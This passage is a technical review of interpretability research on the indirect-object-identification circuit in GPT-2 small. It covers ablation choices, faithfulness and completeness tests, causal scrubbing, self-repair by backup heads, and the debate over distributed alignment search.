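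A mismatch between types of ablation had already distorted a comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used or approximated resample ablation, but the reference circuit came from zero ablation, and none of them recovered it completely. After Miller and colleagues switched to the reference circuit from resample ablation and adapted all three methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

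For the IOI task, the choice of ablation determines how much the circuit has to do. A name should follow "to" in every ABC prompt, so ABC averages preserve whatever the outside heads contribute to predicting a name. The 26 heads only have to determine which name comes next. A researcher who wanted the circuit to also explain why the model predicts a name at all would have to use zero ablation, and would probably find a different set of heads.

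### Comparing the circuit with random ones

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this question into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. They treated a circuit as a set of connections and ablated all other connections by resampling from prompts with new names, so their setup was harsher than the original. They also cite the original faithfulness gap as 0.2, which differs from both 0.46 and the 0.94 that the appendix implies.

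Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit, and the IOI circuit fails all of them.

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to beat the model as the model is to beat the circuit. Shi and colleagues accepted anything from 40% to 60%. The IOI circuit had the higher logit difference on 24% of prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the score of what remains should carry no information about the score of the full model. For the IOI circuit the two were statistically related (p = 0.01), so something relevant to the task survives outside it.
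- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that does nothing. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from those. Several of the circuit's own connections had no more effect than that.

Failing these tests is less damaging than it sounds. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that was always 0.01 below the model would score 0%. The IOI circuit's 24% was the highest score among the four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks, and the others scored between 3% and 10%. The 24% also means that the circuit separates the names better than the whole network on about a quarter of the prompts, so it is not simply a weaker copy of the model. This agrees with the wide spread that Miller and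 colleagues found.

The independence test can detect a very weak dependence if there are enough prompts. The measured dependence was 0.001 for both the IOI circuit and a toy-model circuit that passed the test with p = 0.669. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real failure, so a pass may partly reflect a lack of data.

To test minimality, they removed connections from least to most important, and could remove about 20% of them with little effect on faithfulness. Faithfulness rose at some points and fell at others, as one would expect in a circuit where some heads make the right answer less likely. That 20% of connections can be removed is compatible with the original claim that every head has some effect, because the original test removed heads rather than connections and often removed several other heads first.

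The circuit does much better when compared with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits of each of several sizes by adding random paths from the input to the output. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit of that size probably leaves out some essential connections, which under resample ablation carry information from the wrong prompt. A small circuit could hardly do better than these by chance. This result is stronger evidence for the 26 heads than the 87% figure, which has no such comparison.

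In the last test by Shi and colleagues, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random sets of connections of the same size, as expected, but ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. They saw this only with resampling, not with zero ablation, and treat it as an artefact. One possible reason is that a fully resampled network responds to the other prompt, where neither Mary nor John appears, and so has little preference between them. When only the circuit is resampled, the remaining connections still carry the original names and may favour "John". Whatever the reason, the damage from removing a circuit is not a reliable measure of its quality.

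### Performance and resemblance

The word "faithfulness" covers two aims that can conflict. One is to find the parts that help the model do the task, and the other is to reproduce what the model does, including the parts that get in the way. Mueller and colleagues separated the two in their 2025 benchmark. They start from a score that also subtracts a baseline:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

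Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The original percentage leaves out the baseline, m(∅), which makes no difference if m(∅) is zero but a large difference if the replacement prompt favours the other name.

A method for finding circuits usually ranks connections by importance, so it can produce a circuit of any size. The benchmark evaluates each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the results in two numbers:

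performance ratio = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

model distance = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. A higher ratio is better, while the best possible distance is zero.

The Negative Name Movers show why both are needed. Without them, the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, or 114% of the model's. The circuit performs the task better, but whether it also resembles the model more closely depends on which value for the intact circuit is right. The gap between circuit and model is now 0.51, compared with either 0.46 or the 0.94 implied by the appendix for the intact circuit. If the appendix's value is right, leaving out two heads that the model clearly uses would bring the circuit closer to the model.

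For IOI in GPT-2 small, random rankings have a model distance of 0.75, and the tested methods range from 0.02 to 0.42. Patching every connection separately gives the best result, 0.02. A faster method that estimates the same effects from gradients scores 0.03 when it uses activations from another prompt, but 0.29 when it uses means. Mueller and colleagues expected a difference like this because the benchmark also ablates with activations from other prompts, which matches the first version of the method. Miller and colleagues' point about matching the method to the test applies here too.

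These numbers measure how methods perform across many circuit sizes, and they do not include the 26 heads. They show that ranked lists of connections can closely reproduce the model's behaviour on this task, but the lists do not describe what the connections carry.

### Causal scrubbing

Problems with mean ablation in the IOI work partly motivated causal scrubbing, the most demanding of these tests. It replaces activations with activations from other prompts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It also treats every path from the input to the output as separate, so a head on two paths can receive the real prompt along one and a different prompt along the other. Ablating whole heads does not allow the two paths to be given different prompts.

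Alexandre Variengien, one of the original researchers, later applied a simple version of the method to the IOI circuit. The paths in the circuit received the real prompt, while all other paths received a second prompt from the same template with a different subject and indirect object.

In the first test, information could pass through any MLP layer, as in the original experiments, but only through the circuit's heads, with queries, keys, values and token positions connected as in the published diagram. The second test allowed fewer paths through the MLP layers. The Name Movers' keys and values could depend only on the first MLP layer at the positions of the two names, and heads in the circuit could influence each other only directly. Some inputs that the account leaves unexplained, such as the queries of the S-Inhibition heads, could still use any path.

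| Test | Replacement outside the circuit | Average logit difference | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original faithfulness score | mean over ABC prompts, by head | 3.10 | 87% |
| Scrubbing, MLP layers free | one other prompt, by path | 1.854 | 50% |
| Scrubbing, MLP layers restricted | one other prompt, by path | 0.831 | 22% |

At 1.854, "Mary" is about six times as probable as "John", and at 0.831 a little more than twice as probable.

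The results vary widely between prompts. In the first test the standard deviation was 2.127, which is larger than the average, while the full model's is about 30% of its average. If the values were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed circuit would give "John" the higher logit on about one prompt in five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the full model. Variengien gives the same standard deviation for the second test, although the accompanying percentage (64% of the original logit difference) implies something closer to 2.4. With 100 prompts the averages are precise to about 0.2, so the drop from 87% is not sampling error. Variengien did not know what caused the spread, but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the network.

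#### Why the score falls

Variengien gives two reasons for the difference from 87%. First, resampling is more destructive than averaging, because it brings in another prompt's names. Second, scrubbing selects paths, while the original test selected heads. In the original test, the Name Movers at END could receive the correct output of the Induction heads at S2 by any route, including routes outside the circuit.

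Miller and colleagues later also found lower scores with resampling, which supports the first reason. Their results make the second reason less convincing, because keeping only the circuit's connections raised the score. The two setups use different replacement prompts and calculate percentages differently, so this is not a direct contradiction, but it does show that selecting paths does not always make a test harder to pass.

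The replacement prompts may even have made Variengien's test easier. They were IOI prompts, so they contained a repeated name. If they also kept the name order, S1 was in the same position as in the real prompt, and paths outside the circuit would still have carried the right position signal. Using ABC prompts instead, or IOI prompts with the opposite name order, would show how much of the remaining 50% depends on that signal.

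#### What scrubbing adds to causal abstraction

A full scrubbing test would also have replaced activations inside the circuit, as in the earlier example with the S-Inhibition heads. Variengien gave all the circuit's paths the same real prompt, so both scores, like the 87%, measure importance and not what any head represents.

The two approaches also treat the rest of the network differently. When Wang and colleagues swapped the S-Inhibition heads' output, they left every other head and MLP layer available, and the mixed model predicted the average effects well. Scrubbing replaces the activity of everything outside the hypothesis. A high-level model can therefore pass the first kind of test and fail the second if its variables are correctly located but their effects also depend on parts of the network it leaves out.

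The swaps may have worked well despite a scrubbing score of 50% because the S-Inhibition heads carry a position signal and a name signal that together determine which name scores higher. The size of the gap between the two names' scores may depend on many other paths.

Variengien similarly thinks the scores made the explanation look worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to seriously question the paper's claims. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how the model favours IO, and that many other paths matter but nobody knows how to describe them briefly. Chan judges the same numbers more harshly, calling the circuit importantly incomplete, but notes that the researchers could not have run this test in the original work because their results helped inspire it.

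## Completeness and the backup heads

Half of the circuit scores higher on faithfulness than the whole circuit, so faithfulness gives no reason to include the Negative, Backup and "fuzzy" heads. Wang and colleagues justified including them mainly by a second criterion, completeness. To test completeness, a researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares what is left.

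### The same removal in two networks

Let K be any set of heads in the circuit C. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is again the average logit difference and M is the full model. The circuit is complete if this score is small for every K.

Wang and colleagues explain completeness with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by OR. The model scores 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. A circuit consisting only of C₁ is perfectly faithful, because it also scores 3. But if K is all of C₁, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves an empty circuit that scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. This gap shows that the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both C₁ and C₂ has no gap for any K.

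Of the original paper's three criteria, completeness is the closest to causal abstraction. The two conditions have the same form:

F(M without K) ≈ F(C without K), for every K in C

τ(N under i) = H under ω(i), for every permitted i

Completeness and causal abstraction both require an intervention on the full network to give the same result as the matching intervention on something simpler. Faithfulness is the case of completeness where K, the set of components knocked out of both the circuit and the model, is empty. Minimality compares the circuit only with smaller versions of itself, so it doesn't test how the circuit relates to the model.

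Completeness is still not a claim of causal abstraction. It is tested with mean ablations, which put heads into states that may not occur on any prompt, and its scores are averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. A researcher could fix both problems by setting the heads in K to their values on a source prompt, in both the circuit and the full model, and comparing the two logit differences prompt by prompt. A more basic problem would remain, because the circuit is a smaller network and not an algorithm. Its variables are activations, and a complete circuit could follow the name model, the position model or neither.

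### Random, whole-class and greedy removals

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search for sets with a large gap.

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes every gap from the first two methods as small. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The match with the 87% faithfulness score is a coincidence.) The search covered very few subsets, so the worst gap may be larger.

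The search builds K one head at a time. At each step it draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect to K. The main text describes this as maximising the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in the appendix maximises the change in the circuit's own score. The researchers use the incompleteness score only at the end, to select the worst sets from ten runs. If they ran the algorithm as printed, a search that maximised the incompleteness score at each step might find sets with higher scores.

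The simpler circuit of 13 heads fails even on random subsets and whole classes, where the model without K scores much higher than the circuit without K. The full circuit's additional heads therefore make the account more complete, but the two circuits do about equally badly on greedy sets.

One of the greedy sets consists of two of the three Name Movers (9.9 and 9.6), two of the four Induction heads (5.8 and 5.5) and one of the two Previous Token heads (2.2). If K were a whole class, a large gap would suggest that the model has a substitute for that class. Here every affected class keeps at least one head, and the gap could come from a missing head at any stage or from an interaction between stages. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets and left them for future work.

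All four listed sets contain at least one Induction head and at least one Previous Token head, so the model may have another way to locate S1 that the circuit lacks. This is only a hint, because there are just four sets and the search favours heads with large effects.

The circuit fails the standard of exact abstraction, which must hold for every intervention. It does much better on average over random removals, but those remove about half of every class at once, so they would rarely expose a substitute that matters only when one particular group is removed.

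### Minimality

Completeness has to hold for every K, whereas minimality needs only one favourable K for each head, so it is much easier to meet.

Removing Duplicate Token head 0.1 after the other two heads in its class changes the circuit's score by 1.30, the largest change for any head. Removing Backup Name Mover 9.0 or 11.9 makes the smallest change, from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after nearly all the other heads that write names have been removed. This 0.04 change is about 1% of the full model's logit difference, so the evidence that these two heads belong in the circuit is weak.

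### Removing the Name Movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads write the answer.

They then repeated the path patching from each head to the logits and found that the effects of other heads had changed. The Negative Name Movers had a less negative effect on the right answer than before, and one of them, 10.7, now had a positive effect. Several heads that had helped slightly became the main contributors. The researchers named eight of these the Backup Name Movers.

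The isolated circuit withstands the loss of heads less well than the full model does. According to the minimality table, its score falls from 2.62 to 2.11 without the three Name Movers, then to 0.81 as six Backup heads are removed one by one. Oddly, removing Name Mover 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11, presumably because later heads more than make up for the loss.

If the 5% refers to the full model, the gap for the Name Mover class is about 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3, which is hard to call small. But if 2.62 is the right score for the intact circuit, the gap is already 0.94 before anyone removes a head.

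Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the amount the Backup heads wrote towards the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise matters, they removed the Name Movers again but held the Backup heads at their outputs from an ordinary run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the total drop was about three times as large without the Backup heads' response.

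However, not all eight heads respond when the Name Movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect before and after the ablation, and for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 it changed by at most 0.02. These three are better described as weak Name Movers that are always active. Wang and colleagues included them in the class because they selected heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, not by how much it had grown.

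### What a swap of the Name Movers should show

A head's direct effect is what it writes to the logits itself. Its total effect also includes whatever later components do differently because of it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

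If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The Name Movers have a large direct effect but a small total effect.

Interchange interventions measure total effects, because the rest of the network runs normally after the swap. This is a problem for the most natural alignment of the algorithm's last step, which assigns the variable "answer" to the three Name Movers. If the base prompt's answer is "Mary" and the source prompt's answer is "John", the high-level model predicts "John" after the Name Movers' output is swapped. The table illustrates this prediction with invented numbers.

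| | Name Movers | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Swap, other parts unchanged | −2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Swap, other parts respond | −2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The Name Movers write "John" equally strongly in the second and third rows, but the alignment fails in the third because "Mary" gets the higher logit there. If every prompt behaved like the third row, the interchange intervention accuracy on such pairs would be zero, even though the Name Movers carry exactly what the alignment claims. The failure would show that they are not the only part of the network that carries the answer.

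One remedy is to assign the answer variable to all 13 Name Mover, Backup and Negative heads and swap them together, so that none can respond to the others. This makes the claim less informative, because any large enough group of components near the end of a network that performs the task has to contain the answer. The 13 heads also include two that lower the answer's logit. The other remedy is to freeze the later heads, as path patching does. That tests whether the Name Movers write the answer to the logits, but not whether the whole network behaves as though they held the answer variable.

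### Copy suppression

The Negative Name Movers' part in this response has a fairly complete explanation. McDougall and colleagues describe what head 10.7 does as copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and war", earlier layers predict "love" again after "and". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

Much of the evidence comes from the weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. The researchers also replaced the head with a simplified version that attends only to tokens the model already predicts and can only lower their logits. On ordinary web text, this version kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

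Ablating the Name Movers on an IOI prompt weakens the prediction of "Mary", which leaves less to suppress. The suppression therefore weakens, and part of the lost logit comes back. This recovery doesn't require any head to detect the ablation or take over the Name Movers' function. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct effect changed after the ablation, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two Negative Name Movers.

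The same mechanism links the two negative heads. Once 10.7 has suppressed a name, 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

When the Name Movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the Backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the Name Movers therefore makes the Backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy that name. When McDougall and colleagues computed later heads' queries without the part of the Name Movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most Backup heads behaved much as before. Something else in that output controls them, and nobody has identified it.

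### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout.

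Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside narrow tasks. In models of several families and sizes, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B they did this over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

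Part of the effect, possibly 30%, comes from the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the other components' contributions are slightly larger after the division. If the divisor falls by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which could hide the loss of a head that contributed that much.

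Rescaling matters less on the IOI task, because the score is a difference between two logits. A 2% rise in a logit difference of 3.5 is only 0.07. Gong and colleagues confirmed that rescaling is a minor factor for the Backup heads, which kept about 80% of their increased effect when the layer norms' divisors were held at their ordinary values.

### Swapping two Name Movers at graded strengths

An ablation gives two measurements for each later head, one with the Name Movers intact and one with them ablated. These can't show whether the head switches on when the Name Movers fail or always responds in proportion to them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests which is true by swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 at several strengths.

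Each prompt pair is one template filled in twice, with the two names exchanged. The dose λ is +1 when the Name Movers have their normal activations, 0 when their activations are halfway between their values on the two prompts, and −1 after a full swap, which is an ordinary interchange intervention. Doses below −1 push the activations past their values on the second prompt.

At each dose, the researchers replaced one later head's output with its value on the partner prompt, where the two Name Movers had received a matching dose. The resulting fall in the logit difference is that head's contribution to the right answer. A head that switches on would contribute a constant amount until some dose and then rise. A head that responds in proportion gives a straight line:

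contribution = a + γλ

If γ is negative, the head helps more as the Name Movers' signal weakens. The study calls such a head a counterweight.

The swap can affect ten of the heads under study, all in layers 10 and 11. Seven of them follow a straight line between −1 and +1, all with negative slopes. The table lists the slopes for 10.7 and the Backup heads alongside the changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they ablated all three Name Movers using activations from ABC prompts.

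| Head | Class | Change in effect after ablation | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012 (not clearly different from zero) |
| 11.9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.02 at most | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.02 at most | −0.004 (not clearly different from zero) |

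The three heads with the largest responses come in the same order in both experiments, even though the experiments used different source prompts and measures. The other two heads on a line are Name Mover 10.0, with a slope of −0.055, and head 11.6, with a slope of −0.058. The study lists 11.6 as a Backup Name Mover, although it is not among the original 26 heads.

Head 10.7 accounts for about 70% of the total slope of the seven heads. This share is not directly comparable with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attribute to both Negative Name Movers together, because their figure counts only direct effects and the dose study leaves 10.0 in place.

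The contribution of the other negative head, 11.10, first fell and then rose as the dose decreased. This head receives the Name Movers' signal largely through 10.7. When the researchers included 10.7 in the swap, 11.10's contribution also followed a line, with a slope of −0.27.

For aligning the answer variable, the important dose is −1. Head 10.7's contribution to the original answer rises by 2 × 0.886, or about 1.8 logits, from no swap to a full swap. The third row of the invented example is therefore realistic, and the response is not a side effect of using averages that no prompt produces. A proportional response is also easier to include in a high-level model than a switch. It needs one coefficient, for the fraction of the Name Movers' output that the rest of the network cancels, and no variable for whether the Name Movers are working.

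On the same scale, mean ablation of these heads usually lands near λ = 0, where the Name Movers favour neither name. But on 40% of pairs for head 9.6, and 8% for head 9.9, it lands outside the range between the two prompts. Straight lines no longer fit there, because most heads' responses level off.

The evidence for straight lines is limited because the researchers fitted each line at three doses and checked it at two others between them, so a gentle curve might fit as well. The swap cannot affect heads 9.0 and 9.7 because they are in the same layer as the swapped heads. The researchers also acknowledge that some other component could be inactive normally and switch on only after an ablation. For the Backup heads they did test, though, the name is misleading, because those that respond at all seem to respond on ordinary prompts too.

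### Other ways to define and repair completeness

Gong and colleagues search for backup heads by measuring how much ablating each head changes the model's output, first with the Name Movers present and then without them, and ranking all heads by the increase. The usual methods score heads only in the intact model, where an inactive backup looks the same as a head that does nothing.

This method ranks a random Backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the Name Movers did similar damage, but the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance. The Backup heads therefore respond specifically to the loss of the Name Movers.

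They also used a narrower measure of incompleteness, which compares how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the model when both lose the Name Movers. This excludes any gap that existed beforehand. The published circuit scores 0.30. The original paper's numbers give a similar value, about 0.33, if the intact circuit's logit difference is 2.62, since the difference then falls by 0.51 in the circuit and about 0.18 in the model.

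A circuit can get a good completeness score with the wrong heads. Without the Backup heads, the circuit scores 0.47, and adding the eight top-ranked heads lowers this to 0.24, better than the published list. Instead adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the ablation lowers the score to 0.18, even though removing them resembles removing the real Backup heads much less.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incompleteness to the way connections combine. They sort connections into three kinds of gate:

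- **AND.** The receiver works only if all its inputs are present.
- **OR.** Any one input is enough.
- **ADDER.** Each input contributes its own amount.

Most circuit searches start from a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time. This finds every input to an AND gate, because losing any of them breaks it, but it can miss inputs to an OR gate, because any remaining input is enough to keep the gate on. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one connection at a time finds every input to an OR gate but can miss inputs to an AND gate. Chen and colleagues run both searches. Connections that only the first search finds belong to AND gates, those that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

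They also replace the definition of completeness, because a sample of subsets K may miss the bad ones. In their version, a circuit is complete if the model performs badly without it. This takes a single test, and it catches the missing half in the OR example, since the model still works without C₁. But it no longer compares two networks under the same intervention or includes faithfulness. A circuit that contains only one input of an AND gate can count as complete, because removing that input breaks the gate, even though the circuit cannot do the task by itself.

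The two definitions give different results for the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all 26 heads with their activations on ABC prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75, more than enough to erase the model's preference for the right name. This is an excellent result by the new definition. When K is the whole circuit, the original definition compares this result with that of replacing all 144 heads in the model. Replacing all 144 lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, leaving a gap of about 1.1. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads are replaced.

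The gates also don't describe every head in the circuit. In an AND or OR gate, the other inputs determine whether an input matters, and in an ADDER its contribution is fixed. None of the three lets an input's effect change from negative to positive. The effect of backup head 11.2 does change this way, since the head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 when the Name Movers are intact and raises it by 0.24 when they are removed.

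## Learned directions and alignments that fit any network

The interventions so far have mostly replaced the outputs of whole heads. To change only the position signal or only the name signal, researchers have to intervene on part of a vector.

The usual choice is a direction. If h is an activation and v is a vector of length 1, the number v · h measures how far h extends along v. Patching along v replaces this number with its value on the source prompt and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged:

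h_patched = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

Here h_b is the activation on the base prompt and h_s is the activation on the source prompt. To patch several perpendicular directions at once, the researcher adds one such term for each direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds v by gradient descent. The researcher picks a place in the network and a variable of the high-level model, then samples pairs of prompts. DAS patches the network along the current v, measures how far the output is from the high-level model's prediction, and adjusts v to reduce the gap, leaving the network's weights fixed. In the small network whose hidden units mixed two inputs, DAS could find the 20-degree rotation that makes every swap succeed.

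Swapping whole attention heads requires no training before the test. But distributed alignment search (DAS) searches a huge space of directions and keeps the best, so a good result could reflect either what the network does or how extensive the search was.

### One direction for position

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. Their base and source prompts differ only in the order of the first two names, so under the position model, the network should switch its answer from IO to S. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places.

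They report two measures. One is the share of patches after which the network outputs S. The other is the fractional fall in the logit difference:

shift = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before)

A shift of 0% means no change, 100% means the two names are equally likely, and anything higher means S is now more likely. The table gives averages over prompts for patches at END.

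| What is patched | Shift | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 8, all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, only the part the Name Movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the same, only the rest | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Layer-8 MLP, all of it | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer-8 MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, only the part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
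| the same, only the rest | 0% | 0.0% |

The residual stream after layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the Name Movers, which read it. Intervening on a single direction there is enough to reverse the network's preference between the two names on average.

The mixed model predicts a shift of about this size. In Wang and colleagues' formula, inverting only the position signal lowers the logit difference from 3.30 to −1.32, a fall of 140%. The close match is partly luck, because the prompts differ and Makelov and colleagues average the percentages instead of the logit differences. The position model predicts that every answer will flip, but about a quarter do not. That is less surprising under the mixed model, because the name signal is unchanged and still favours the right answer.

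Evidence that does not depend on DAS also supports this direction. Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in the residual stream that most strongly moves the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along this computed direction gives a shift of 111.5%, and its cosine similarity with the learned direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors. The learned direction also has 91% of its length in the 192 dimensions that the Name Movers' queries can read, compared with about half for a random vector. So the learned direction is close to what the Name Movers use according to the circuit analysis.

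When DAS used 100 directions in the residual stream, the shift rose to 190% and the share of flipped answers to 89%. Replacing the whole stream, which includes those 100 directions, produces a shift of only 123.6%. The learned patch therefore has a larger effect than any real change of name order has at this point in the network, probably in part because the patch was optimised for that effect.

### A direction in a layer that seems idle

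The layer-8 MLP is between the same two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it, and replacing its whole activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. Yet replacing only the activation's component along a direction found by DAS removes almost half of the logit difference.

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer do not affect the MLP's output. The learned direction has a large component in these causally disconnected dimensions. Patching that component alone has no effect, but removing it from the direction reduces the shift from 46.7% to 13.5%.

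Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden units and output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input, so y = x. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. h₂ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero on every input. Only h₃ seems to carry x to the output.

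Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source and base differ along v only because h₁ differs. The patch can only move the activation along v, so it raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The change to h₁ has no effect, but the change to h₂ adds 4 to the output. Variation in the disconnected unit h₁ has therefore activated the dormant unit h₂, and the output is the same as if the patch had replaced x.

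No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero. Restricting patches to values that real inputs produce still allows this patch, because the value inserted along v is the real value from the source, and only its combination with the rest of the base activation is new. Aligning x with v therefore gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

In the MLP, the disconnected component of the learned direction clearly separates the two name orders, while the component that affects the output separates them much less. The components have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture (0.71 each) that Makelov and colleagues prove is most effective. Along the direction that moves the Name Movers' attention, the MLP's output barely varied with name order before the patch but varied strongly after it.

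They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its hidden units will vary with the signal whether or not the MLP uses it. Its output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one the later component reads. Combining a hidden direction that varies with the signal with one that writes to the later component produces the effect.

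If this is right, the MLP's learned weights should hardly matter. To test this, the researchers ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one, trained a patch on its hidden units, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the real MLP did. This result is the best evidence that the 46.7% reflects the layer's place in the network and not a position variable learned in training.

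### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for an illusion also classifies good explanations as illusions, and that the reported cases come from poor choices in training and evaluation.

The test removes the disconnected component of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃, the direction in the small network that Makelov and colleagues had presented as faithful. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the component of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected. With the inputs 1 and 5, patching along h₃ gives 5, but patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8, so h₃ is also an illusion by this test.

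The figure of 1.8 comes from applying the patching formula, which assumes a vector of length 1, to (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the illusion larger, but in this example it makes the illusion disappear. Their broader objection still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction v also gives 5 after rescaling. Only one combination of hidden units affects the output, and removing the disconnected component turns both directions into that combination. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and looks less illusory than h₃, so the test does not single out v in either case.

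The detail matters less for GPT-2 small. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code does rescale the components, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is not caused by patching with a shorter vector. In addition, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so removing the disconnected component does not reduce every direction to the same one.

Activations vary with the input in some directions, and later layers ignore some directions. Nothing in training prevents these two sets of directions from overlapping, so a faithful representation will usually have some component that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect in the MLP should be common, but they regard it as a fact about distributed representations that interpretability methods should find.

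Their objections to the experiments are more specific:

- **The measure.** The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. In their own work with the language model Alpaca, they see interchange intervention accuracies of about 85%. A fractional shift can also be large when nothing of interest has happened. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, but the answer stays the same.
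- **The activation plots.** How well a direction separates two groups of prompts is a correlation. It does not show which component causes the effect.
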